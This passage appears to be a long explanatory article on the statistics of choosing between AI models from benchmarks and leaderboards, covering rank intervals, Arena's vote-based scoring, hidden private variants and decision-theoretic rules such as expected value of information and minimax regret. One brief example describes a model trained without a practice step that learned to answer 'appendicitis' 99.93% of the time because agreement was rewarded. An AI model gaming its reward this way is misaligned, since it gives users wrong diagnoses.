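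| Model | Score | Rivals significantly better | Rivals significantly worse | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 0 | 6 | 1 to 4 |
| B | 82% | 0 | 4 | 1 to 6 |
| C | 81% | 0 | 4 | 1 to 6 |
| D | 80% | 0 | 3 | 1 to 7 |
| E | 79% | 1 | 3 | 2 to 7 |

The correction changes the result for D, which is 4 points behind A. That gap has a one-sided p-value of 0.010, which would pass a single test at 0.025. But it is the seventh smallest of the nine p-values from A's comparisons, and Holm's limit for the seventh is 0.025/3, or 0.0083. D therefore doesn't count as significantly worse than A, and A's interval extends to rank 4 instead of 3.

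Each of these intervals has at least a 95% chance of containing its own model's true rank. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that this guarantee is too weak for someone who looks at the ranking and then picks a model from it. That person needs all the intervals to be right at once. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) tested two existing methods that provide this stricter guarantee, using 395 models. One applies Holm's procedure to all pairs of models together. The other, named after Romano and Wolf, resamples the data to find how large the biggest standardised gap would be by chance. It usually gives narrower intervals because it allows for the correlation between tests.

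Bootstrap intervals for a model's rank can miss the true rank too often when models are tied. To compute them, the tester redraws the questions at random many times, ranks the models each time, and reports the middle 95% of each model's ranks. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, these intervals covered the true rank only about 66% of the time when some models were tied, against 98% for their own method. This happens because every redrawn test starts from the observed scores, so a lead that came from luck tends to reappear. The test of coverage was strict, since an interval for one of five tied models had to include all five of the ranks they shared. Exact ties are rare in practice, and without them the bootstrap also covered 98%. But models near the top of a leaderboard are often close enough for the problem to matter.

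Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains, which gives small observed leads less weight. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third-placed system in 26.4%. Each leader's 80% rank interval ran from 1 to 6. They then grouped systems into a tier if their intervals all shared at least one rank, which put 13 systems in the top tier. The size of that tier depends heavily on the interval level chosen, growing to 29 systems with 99% intervals.

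### The set of models that may be best

Someone who only wants the best model doesn't need to know whether another is sixth or ninth. Multiple Comparisons with the Best, an older statistical method, returns a set of models that is guaranteed to contain the best one, usually with 95% confidence. It drops a model only if another leads it by more than a given margin.

For the ten models above, the margin is 2.42 paired standard errors, or 4.2 points. The multiplier is larger than the 1.64 for a single one-sided test because each model is compared with nine others. If A is truly the best, it is excluded only if another model scores more than 4.2 points higher by chance, and the multiplier limits the probability of that to 5%. B, C and D are within 4.2 points of A, while E is 5 points behind, so the set of possible winners is A, B, C and D.

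*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) applied a version of this method to data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of freely available models. When its simulations redrew the prompts, the reported winner was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% sets included the best model as often as they should, but they contained 8 to 35 models.

Those figures don't measure how much a buyer would lose by picking the reported winner. If thirty models are within half a point of each other, the winner will seldom be the best, but it will usually be almost as good. A large set does show that the test gives little reason to prefer the top model to a cheaper one in the set.

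The set of possible winners can also be small. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) used another method to build such sets, and the one it built from votes on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena contained a single model.

### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Chatbot Arena started in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. It has no fixed questions or answer key. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score s and assumes that

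P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of the time. The software looks for the scores that make the actual votes most likely. Two models can be compared even if they were never matched directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

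LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a post about its ranking software, includes sample results with a 95% interval for each score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1124 with a variance of 10.85, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points and an interval of ±6.5 points.

Those intervals cover random variation in votes but not every bias in how people vote. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (May 2026) reported two biases in votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation.

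In November 2025, LMArena also changed how it reports ranks. Each model now has a raw rank, which is its place in the order of scores, and a rank spread. Arena calculates the spread for a model M from the separate 95% intervals:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above M's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above M's lower limit

This is the usual overlap check, which is too strict for comparing a single pair of models. If two independent scores have equal standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 3.92 standard errors, whereas a difference of 2.77 is enough to be significant in a direct test.

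In the votes that Neuhof and Benjamini analysed, DeepSeek R1 led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.7 points, but their intervals overlapped by 0.4 points, so the non-overlap rule didn't separate them. A direct test of the difference that treats the two scores as independent gives a p-value of about 0.008.

For a whole leaderboard, though, Arena's rule of counting one model as better when the two intervals don't overlap can be too lenient, because it doesn't correct for the number of models. It is about as strict as dividing the 5% risk among nine rivals, and Neuhof and Benjamini's data had 45 models. Qwen3-235B led GPT-4.1 by 14.2 points and their intervals didn't quite overlap, so the rule counted Qwen3 as better. Holm's procedure didn't, so GPT-4.1's best possible rank moved from 10 to 9.

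The two methods mostly agree in practice. The corrected rank intervals matched Arena's spreads for 23 of the 45 models, including all of the top ten. They were wider for 21 models, often by only a place or two, and narrower for one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only possible leader under both methods. A buyer can use Arena's spreads as a fair approximation of the corrected intervals, though they lack the same formal guarantee. Neither method shows how much a rank depends on a handful of votes.

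Arena's advice on reading the spreads is less reliable. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. OpenAI's o3 had a spread of 2 to 7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash one of 4 to 8, which makes them tied. But o3 led by 18.9 points, more than four standard errors of the difference, and their score intervals were well apart. The spreads overlap because each model is hard to separate from several others between them. Xu and colleagues' tiers have the same weakness, since two systems in one tier can still differ significantly. To compare two models, a buyer should look at the gap between their scores.

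### When developers choose among private variants

Selection can also happen before a model appears on a leaderboard. If a developer tests many versions in private and publishes only the highest scorer, the public score is already the maximum of several noisy results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models and found that some developers did this. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, the one model that came out of those tests entered the leaderboard in second place.

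Several members of the team work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. They tried the practice by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism. A developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise, and the interval around the published score doesn't account for that selection.

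The size of the gain is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that these numbers depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 equally good variants would on average be 14 points too high.

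Much of the disagreement is about what counts as distortion. Singh and colleagues say the variants differ in true skill as well as luck, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model. LMArena considers that part a benefit because it helps developers release their best work. Buyers benefit too, if the version on sale is the one people voted for. Singh and colleagues reply that the system is still unfair to developers who test only one version, because a weaker family of models with many entries can rank above a stronger family with one. LMArena says its policy, published in March 2024, lets any developer test as many variants as its capacity allows.

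Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which limits how much luck can raise the best score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a published lead must be to hold up after a given number of hidden attempts. Depending on how similar the variants were assumed to be, 27 related variants required the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones. That lead was 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a single attempt.

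An outsider can't measure that similarity, because the losing variants stay private. It can also be lower than it seems. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation was 0.90 across all the questions but only 0.46 between the scores that would decide the ranking. Those scores weighted two benchmarks equally, and the smaller one, with 9% of the questions, accounted for 91% of the random variation.

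Private testing matters most for leads that would otherwise be convincing. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models lacked statistical support even before allowing for hidden variants. One of the other three gaps, the third-placed model's lead, lost its support when they assumed just three private attempts.

Singh and colleagues also raised two problems unrelated to picking a lucky maximum. First, they estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which developers can use for training. In their experiment, a training mix with 70% Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show how much a developer would gain on Arena itself. The second problem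 was that Arena had quietly withdrawn 205 of the 243 models, which can break the chains of shared opponents that Bradley–Terry scores depend on.

LMArena initially promised to mark a score as provisional if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Under a broader rule introduced in September 2025, it marks any model that it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has collected enough new votes. New votes reduce the effect of luck in the old ones. If a variant's score was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would on average halve the excess.

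Singh and colleagues had also asked for a public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time, and a ban on withholding any variant's score. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopts neither. It lets developers test multiple variants and gives them the results privately, so a buyer still can't see how many variants a developer tested to get a published score.

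## The case for choosing by rank

A buyer choosing between A and B needs to know only which has the higher true rate, not that A's is 84%. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has developed the fullest argument for relying on order. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, starts by asking why the field progressed even though researchers put test questions online and competed over them for years, when under statistical theory they should have locked them away. His explanation, in an essay about the book for the institute, is that scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, while the order of models largely does.

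### Why the order can be right when the scores are wrong

Many faults in a test move every score in the same direction. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, imagine two benchmarks that differ only in their share of random labels. Accuracy on the two would differ, although both measure the same ability. Suppose the answer key is wrong for one in ten of the 400 questions, and neither model gets credit for answering those questions correctly. Models with true rates of 84% and 82% would then score 75.6% and 73.8% on average. Both scores fall by more than 8 points, but the gap shrinks only from 2.0 points to 1.8. This depends on the fault affecting both models about equally.

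Random error also affects a ranking less than a score. Engineers apply this idea, which they call ordinal optimization, when they compare designs by noisy simulation. According to *Ordinal Optimization* (2013), an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science*, the correct order emerges exponentially fast as data accumulate, much faster than precise values do. If model A is truly 2 points better than model B, a test of 400 questions ranks them in the wrong order about 12% of the time. With 1,600 questions, that risk falls to about 1%, while the margin of error on the gap only halves.

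Adding questions helps much less when the two models are close. If A were truly better by half a point, the risk of ranking them in the wrong order would be about 39% with 400 questions and 28% with 1,600.

### ImageNet and ImageNot

The historical evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that was the main image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, equal to about five years of progress, but the models' ranking barely changed. AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, ranked 64th on both sets.

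Each extra point on the old photographs came with roughly 1.1 extra points on the new ones. If researchers had merely tuned their models to the old set, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they recovered almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest ones.

Salaudeen and Hardt tried a much larger change, to see whether the same models would have won over the years on a completely different dataset. Their dataset, ImageNot, has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, like ImageNet, but its classes are deliberately unrelated to ImageNet's. Software selected the images from a web crawl by their captions, and nobody checked the labels.

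They then trained six landmark network architectures from scratch on ImageNot. Every architecture had the same tuning budget, and the researchers fixed the rules in advance so that they couldn't keep adjusting until the expected order appeared. The best accuracy was about 50%, against about 85% on ImageNet, yet the architectures ranked in the same order on both datasets. A straight line through the pairs of scores explained 98% of the variation.

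This is strong evidence about designs that differ a lot, but weaker evidence about close rivals, because the six architectures span a decade of progress. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, the two best architectures swapped places, though their error bars overlapped. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), an analysis of what benchmark results can justify, similarly notes that the order of ImageNet models stays largely the same whether a tester counts only the model's first guess or any of its first five, but that finer comparisons depend on the scoring rule.

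ImageNet rankings were also less useful for some practical work. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) further trained 19 ImageNet models on six practical tasks, tuning each one carefully. On four of the tasks (grading eye disease, detecting melanoma, identifying diseased cassava leaves and classifying satellite images), architectures newer than VGG, a 2014 design, brought little or no gain. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, ten extra points on ImageNet were associated with half a point or less on those four tasks and about three points on classifying proteins in cells.

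The eye-disease models had room to improve. Fang and colleagues' best entries scored 0.896, while the winner of a public competition scored 0.936 on the same scale, partly by using extra data and combining several models. Still, a buyer who followed the ImageNet ranking on those four tasks would have lost little. The ranking didn't help much either, and the buyer would have done better to work on the data than on choosing an architecture.

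### Equal preparation for language models

Hardt doesn't assume that the stability of ImageNet rankings extends to language models. ImageNet researchers trained their models on the same photographs, but language models are trained on web crawls that differ between developers, so one model may have seen far more material like the test than another. Many language benchmarks also combine scores from many tasks into one ranking, and in some of these benchmarks, adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

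The remedy that Hardt and colleagues propose for unequal preparation is to train every model for the test before giving it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this with 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's own training examples, meaning that they continued its training on a small, specific set. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then compared the benchmarks' rankings using Kendall's τ:

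τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of models that two benchmarks rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Measure | Models as released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
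| Pairs of models in the same order | 76% | 88% |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average τ between NQ-Open (factual questions) and the rest | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variance on the first principal component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for the Qwen family of models only | 74% | 93% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The first principal component is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. When it captures 86% of that variation, one number per model describes most of the results.

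To check whether fine-tuning had created this agreement, for instance by making the models more alike, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, the resulting ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (average τ of 0.78), which suggests that the order existed before fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, the average τ was only 0.51.

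These results concern what a model can achieve after fine-tuning, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. A hospital that buys access to A and writes some prompts is using the model as released. In the same experiment, two benchmarks ranked about one in four pairs of released models in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues agree that direct testing is still the way to judge whether a model is ready to deploy, and they acknowledge that some commercial providers don't easily allow fine-tuning.

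A buyer has good reason not to rely only on the benchmark closest to the job. Even the two mathematics benchmarks ranked many models differently before fine-tuning, and no benchmark matches an organisation's work exactly. But that doesn't make the ranking by potential apply to a model that nobody will fine-tune.

Equal preparation also requires suitable training examples, which many benchmarks lack. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used reinforcement learning instead, which rewards a model for good answers rather than showing it examples to copy. The model first practises on one question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times without seeing the answer key, and the software rewards answers that match the majority. After this training, the rank correlation between the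 mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

On published scores, versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with extra reasoning training led the original by 27 points on average. The lead almost vanished after Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same preparation, so part of what looked like skill was familiarity with the task. Those 27 points can still matter to a buyer who will use the models as sold. The better-prepared model will answer more of the buyer's questions correctly if they resemble the test, but its lead may disappear in the buyer's own use if it is only familiar with the benchmark's format.

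Majority voting is a poor guide for writing code, where many different programs can be correct, and Wang and Heckel haven't yet tried it on agents. The method can also fail badly without its first step, the practice question. On a clinical diagnosis test, one model that skipped this step learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time because its answers were rewarded for agreeing with each other.

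### How far rankings of models as sold agree

Direct tests of commercial models are more relevant for buyers who won't fine-tune. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every model in the same harness. Across the 96 model configurations with scores for all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.79. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page reports a similar median correlation of 0.73 across its own collection, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

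Spearman's correlation compares the ranks themselves and is usually higher than Kendall's τ. For bell-shaped data, a Spearman correlation of 0.79 corresponds to a τ of about 0.59, so two benchmarks put about 80% of pairs in the same order. That is only slightly higher than the 76% for Zhang and colleagues' open models before fine-tuning.

Much of this agreement comes from comparing new models with old ones. Almost any benchmark will put a 2026 model above a 2023 model, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. Zhu found that release date explained about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the interval for the drop included zero. Zhu advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time, but the order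 of those models is also the least certain.

Some evidence suggests that leading models are becoming more specialised. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component's share on four older benchmarks fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The last period had only four models, so the fall is only a hint. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a small second component, of borderline significance, for models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. An engineering department choosing a coding agent has some reason to give the agentic benchmarks more weight than an overall ranking does.

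### What a wrong order costs

Even an unreliable ranking might be good enough, because the models it is most likely to put in the wrong order are the ones that differ least. On Recht and colleagues' new photographs, the original first- and fourth-placed models both scored 72.2%, so picking the wrong one would have made almost no difference to accuracy. In the running example, the interval for A's lead goes down to −1.4 points. If B really were better by that much, a hospital that chose A would get about 140 more wrong summaries in every 10,000. A much worse mistake is unlikely, because if B were better by 5 points, A's 2-point lead on the benchmark would require a chance error of four standard errors.

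How much 140 errors matter depends on what each one does to a patient, and decision theory provides a formal way to weigh that harm. The argument also depends on models with similar benchmark scores performing similarly at work. If A and B differ mainly in one subject, and the buyer works mostly in that subject, a 2-point gap on the benchmark could be a very large one in use. A change of harness can have a similar effect.

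Choosing by rank is also quick. Looking up a ranking takes minutes, while reliably detecting a 2-point gap takes about 2,350 questions that somebody has to write and grade. Wang and Heckel timed all three ranking methods on a very small model and found that direct testing was the fastest, at 19 minutes. Their own method took 6.6 times as long, and ordinary fine-tuning took about 32 times as long.

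Another drawback of slow testing is that the models keep changing. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, about once every four weeks. An organisation that spends three months comparing A and B may find that a better model has replaced both. Someone who can switch models easily can follow the ranking, watch for problems and choose again at the next release. Switching this often is much less attractive for a hospital that needs a new safety approval for every change.

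For models as sold, this evidence supports using rankings to make a shortlist. If the benchmark resembles the work, the buyer can then choose from the shortlist by price or speed. An organisation that plans to fine-tune an open model can rely on rank more heavily, provided the ranked models were also prepared equally. Neither kind of ranking can show that the top model is good enough to use. ImageNet's top model still ranked third on the new photographs, but its accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

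## The case for choosing by expected benefit, whatever the interval

Choosing by rank works if the order of the models is usually right. Decision theorists go further and say the buyer should choose the model with the higher expected benefit even when the interval around its lead includes zero, as it does for A and B.

The argument comes from medicine. *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) argues that a health service choosing between treatments should compare only their average net benefits, the value of each treatment's results minus its costs. It calls the rules of statistical inference "arbitrary and entirely irrelevant" to that decision. The paper is about treatments, so applying it to A and B is an extrapolation, but in both cases someone has a noisy comparison of two options and must use one of them.

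### Keeping the current system is also a choice

*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020), a statistician's explanation of Claxton's argument, gives the net benefit of one option over another as

INB = K × Δe − Δc

where Δe is the difference in results, Δc is the difference in cost and K is what the decision maker would pay for one more unit of result. Suppose an organisation sends a model a million requests a year and each failure costs it $5. One percentage point of accuracy is then worth $50,000 a year, and A's 2-point lead is worth $100,000 if the two models cost the same to run. A would remain the better buy until it cost 10 cents more per request than B.

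Suppose the organisation already uses B and could switch to A for free. A manager who insists on statistical significance would see p = 0.31 and keep B, at an expected cost of $100,000 a year. If the organisation had installed A first, the manager would keep A on the same data, so the choice would depend on the order of installation, which has nothing to do with how well either model works.

With a flat prior on the gap, the true gap follows a bell curve centred on 2.0 points with a standard deviation of 1.73, the paired standard error. The probability that A is better is then about 88%. Under Claxton's argument, the buyer should choose A even if that probability is only 51%, as long as the expected net benefit is positive.

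Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has made a similar case against significance tests for two decades. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), he points out that tests usually allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, but a 10% to 20% chance of rejecting one that is better. Statistical theory doesn't justify the difference. The tests also don't account for how much harm each mistake would do.

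Manski's example is an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The interval for the difference in death rates ran from −17.3 to +5.7 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that they had observed no benefit. Manski replies that a clinician could reasonably have read those numbers as suggestive evidence in favour of the drugs, and that standard care for a new disease had no good track record to justify deferring to it. Much larger trials later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. Doctors in early 2020 could use only what they knew then, so the later results don't refute Manski's argument. But those doctors also knew that most candidate drugs fail, and a calculation of expected benefit should include that.

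Health services make decisions in roughly this way. Britain's NICE advises the health service on which treatments to fund. When it uses an economic model to assess a new treatment, it asks whether the treatment has the larger net benefit, not whether its effect is statistically significant, according to *Exploring graphical approaches to assess the impact of an additional trial*.

### What knowing the truth would be worth

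Claxton does use the interval to decide whether to collect more evidence, which is a separate question from which option to choose in the meantime. The usual starting point for deciding whether to collect more is the expected value of perfect information, which *Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations* (2015) describes as the expected loss from deciding on current evidence instead of on the truth.

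For A and B, the buyer loses by choosing A only if B is really better. Under the flat prior, the chance of that is about 12%, and in those cases B is better by 0.86 points on average, worth about $43,000 a year. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of about $5,300. The general formula for two options is

EVPI = s × [ φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z)) ], with z = |m| / s

Here m is the expected net benefit of one option over the other, and s is its standard deviation, both in dollars. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the share of the area under that curve to the left of z. The part in square brackets is the unit normal loss integral, which *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in Two-Dimensions* (2022) traces to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s.

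If B is already in place and switching costs $60,000, the expected first-year gain from switching falls to $40,000. Switching is still right, but by a smaller margin, so further evidence comparing the systems is worth more.

| | Free choice between A and B | B in place, switching costs $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from choosing A (m) | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Standard deviation of the gain (s) | $86,500 | $86,500 |
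| Probability that A is the right choice | 88% | 68% |
| Value of perfect information | $5,300 | $18,000 |
| Value of 400 more questions | $1,300 | $9,400 |

No test gives perfect information, so the last row is more practical. To calculate it, the buyer replaces s in the formula with

s² / √( s² + t² )

where t is the standard error of the new test, also in dollars. Another 400 questions would have the same standard error as the first 400, so t equals s. In the free choice they are worth only $1,300, or just over $3 each. If writing and grading a question costs more than that, the buyer should choose A and stop testing. Even the 2,350 questions needed to detect a 2-point gap reliably would be worth only about $4,000, or $1.70 each.

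Subtracting the cost of a test from its value gives the expected net benefit of sampling. Vervaart's *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* uses it to help health authorities decide whether the evidence on a new drug is sufficient or whether to wait for longer follow-up. Software can also select more informative test questions. The method in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025), for instance, favours questions that the leading candidates answer differently.

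All of these values rise in proportion to the stakes, while the p-value stays at 0.31. With 10,000 requests a year, perfect information about A and B would be worth $53, too little to justify an afternoon's work. With 100 million requests, it would be worth $530,000.

### Choosing without a prior

The flat prior is convenient but hard to defend, because it makes a 50-point gap as plausible as a 1-point gap. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, a rule that needs no prior. Regret is the benefit lost by not choosing the option that is actually best. Each way of choosing has a largest expected regret across all possible states of the world, and the rule picks the way of choosing for which this maximum is smallest.

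With two models, the expected regret is a simple product:

regret = probability of choosing the worse model × how much worse it is

A buyer who always picks the higher scorer on a 400-question test has a 12% chance of picking the worse system if the true gap is 2 points, for an expected regret of about 0.25 points. Expected regret is lower when the gap is much larger, because the buyer rarely picks the worse system, and when it is much smaller, because a wrong pick loses little. It peaks at 0.29 points, or $14,700 a year, when the true gap is 1.3 points.

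A buyer who keeps B unless A is significantly better faces the largest expected regret when A is truly 2.8 points better. The test then fails to reach significance 62% of the time, and the expected regret is 1.77 points, or $88,700 a year, six times the maximum for picking the higher scorer. Minimax regret would justify the significance rule only if the buyer counted each dollar lost by wrongly adopting A as heavily as about $280 lost by wrongly keeping B.

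Manski reports that in common settings the minimax-regret rule is close to choosing the option with the highest average result. A buyer can therefore defend picking the top scorer without relying on a flat prior.

The same reasoning allows much smaller tests. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov, also an economist, recalculated how many patients were needed for a melanoma trial that had enrolled 1,939. Its planners had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which implies an acceptable regret of 0.17 × 5, or 0.85 points. Manski and Tetenov found that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret within that limit, even after counting the harm from a side effect of surgery.

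For A and B, a 20% chance of missing a 2-point gap implies an acceptable regret of 0.4 points. About 220 questions would achieve that, compared with 2,350 for a conventional test, so the existing 400 are enough. This standard is easier to meet because the choice only has to lose little on average. A developer who wants to announce that A is better than B still needs the larger test.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, extend this framework from medicine to machine learning. They object to choosing an algorithm by its accuracy on one held-out test set, which is how most leaderboards work. They propose listing the populations in which someone might use the algorithm, including ones that differ from the one the data came from, and calculating the regret in each.

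Suppose B might do up to 3 points better against A on the buyer's own requests than it did on the benchmark. The maximum regret from picking the higher scorer then rises from 0.29 points to about 1.5, and adding benchmark questions won't bring it back down. But someone has to decide which populations are possible and how far they might differ from the benchmark, and Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that the calculations are often demanding.

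### Whether to test before choosing

A significance test makes more sense if a non-significant result leads to further testing instead of a decision to keep B. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, build a rule on that idea. The decision maker adopts the new option if its lead is large enough, rejects it if its deficit is large enough, and otherwise runs another study. They use minimax regret to set the cut-off, which depends on the next study's cost and precision.

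The conventional cut-off of 1.96 standard errors is appropriate only when another study would be very cheap. If that study is as precise as the first, it has to cost 0.15% of the standard error, measured in the same units as the benefit. For A and B that is about $130 for 400 new questions, or 32 cents each. A buyer who can generate and grade questions automatically might be able to run a study at that price, but a hospital that pays doctors to check summaries can't, so it should accept weaker evidence before choosing.

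Epanomeritakis and Viviano suggest that researchers publish an "A-value" (A for abstention), the highest cost at which another study would still be worthwhile. Unlike a p-value, it depends on the stakes. They calculated it for 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout of each. The median was about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000 because a few programmes had both weak evidence and a lot of benefit at risk. Only three of the 42 would justify a follow-up study that cost $500,000.

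Their rule leaves out the benefit lost while waiting for results, an omission they consider reasonable when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy. AI models are used for only a short time, so the omission matters more. If B stays in use during a three-month test, the organisation gives up an expected $25,000, nearly five times the value of perfect information. When switching is free, it should move to A immediately and do any further testing while A is in use.

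### When uncertainty changes the choice

Claxton's rule is simplest when the buyer can reverse the decision at no cost. A later paper on NICE, *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011), concluded that a positive expected net benefit is necessary but not sufficient for approving a treatment. Training and equipment cost money that a health service can't get back if new evidence reverses the decision. Approval can also keep researchers from gathering that evidence, because doctors may think it unethical to withhold an approved treatment from half the patients in a trial. A health service might therefore do better to restrict a promising treatment to research for a while.

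The second problem is less serious for AI, since an organisation that has adopted A can usually send a sample of the same requests to B and compare the answers. Irrecoverable costs can matter more, because new models arrive often. Switching to A would take a little over seven months to recover its $60,000 cost. If a better model is likely to replace both A and B before then, the organisation should keep B and wait, even though A is probably better. Testing on another 400 questions before switching is worth $9,400, but each month of delay costs an expected $8,300, so the test would have to be quick and cheap.

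Some harm also can't be undone. Switching back to B won't help a patient who received the wrong drug because A left an allergy out of a summary. The buyer can include such harm in the cost of a failure, but A's 64 wrong answers on a benchmark may not include the rare kind of mistake that causes it. That is a reason to begin with a small, supervised deployment, so that staff can find serious errors before many patients are exposed. Claxton and colleagues note that NICE might rightly reject even a free treatment if its potential for harm is uncertain enough.

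Many organisations are risk-averse and would rather lose $10,000 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1 million, though the two have the same average regret. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) squares the regret before averaging, so large losses count for more. The best policy is then to split patients between the treatments in proportions that reflect the strength of the evidence. With a flat prior, the same method would send about 98% of requests to A and 2% to B, so this form of caution hardly changes the choice even though the interval includes zero.

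An organisation that makes many separate decisions also has less reason for caution, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out across them. *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation* lists this pooling of risk among the differences between decision theory and the more conservative rules of evidence-based medicine. Pooling works only if the risks are independent. A hospital group that installs A in every department has in effect made a single large decision, because a weakness in A would affect every department at once.

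If a model must meet a minimum safety standard, the interval can determine which one to deploy. Suppose the hospital will deploy a model only if it is 95% sure that the model gets at least 80% of answers right, and suppose B costs 15 cents less per request. B's expected net benefit is then $50,000 a year higher than A's. But with a flat prior on each model's accuracy, the probability of meeting the standard is about 98.5% for A and 85% for B, so the hospital must choose A. If B had scored 82% on 1,600 questions instead of 400, it would have passed.

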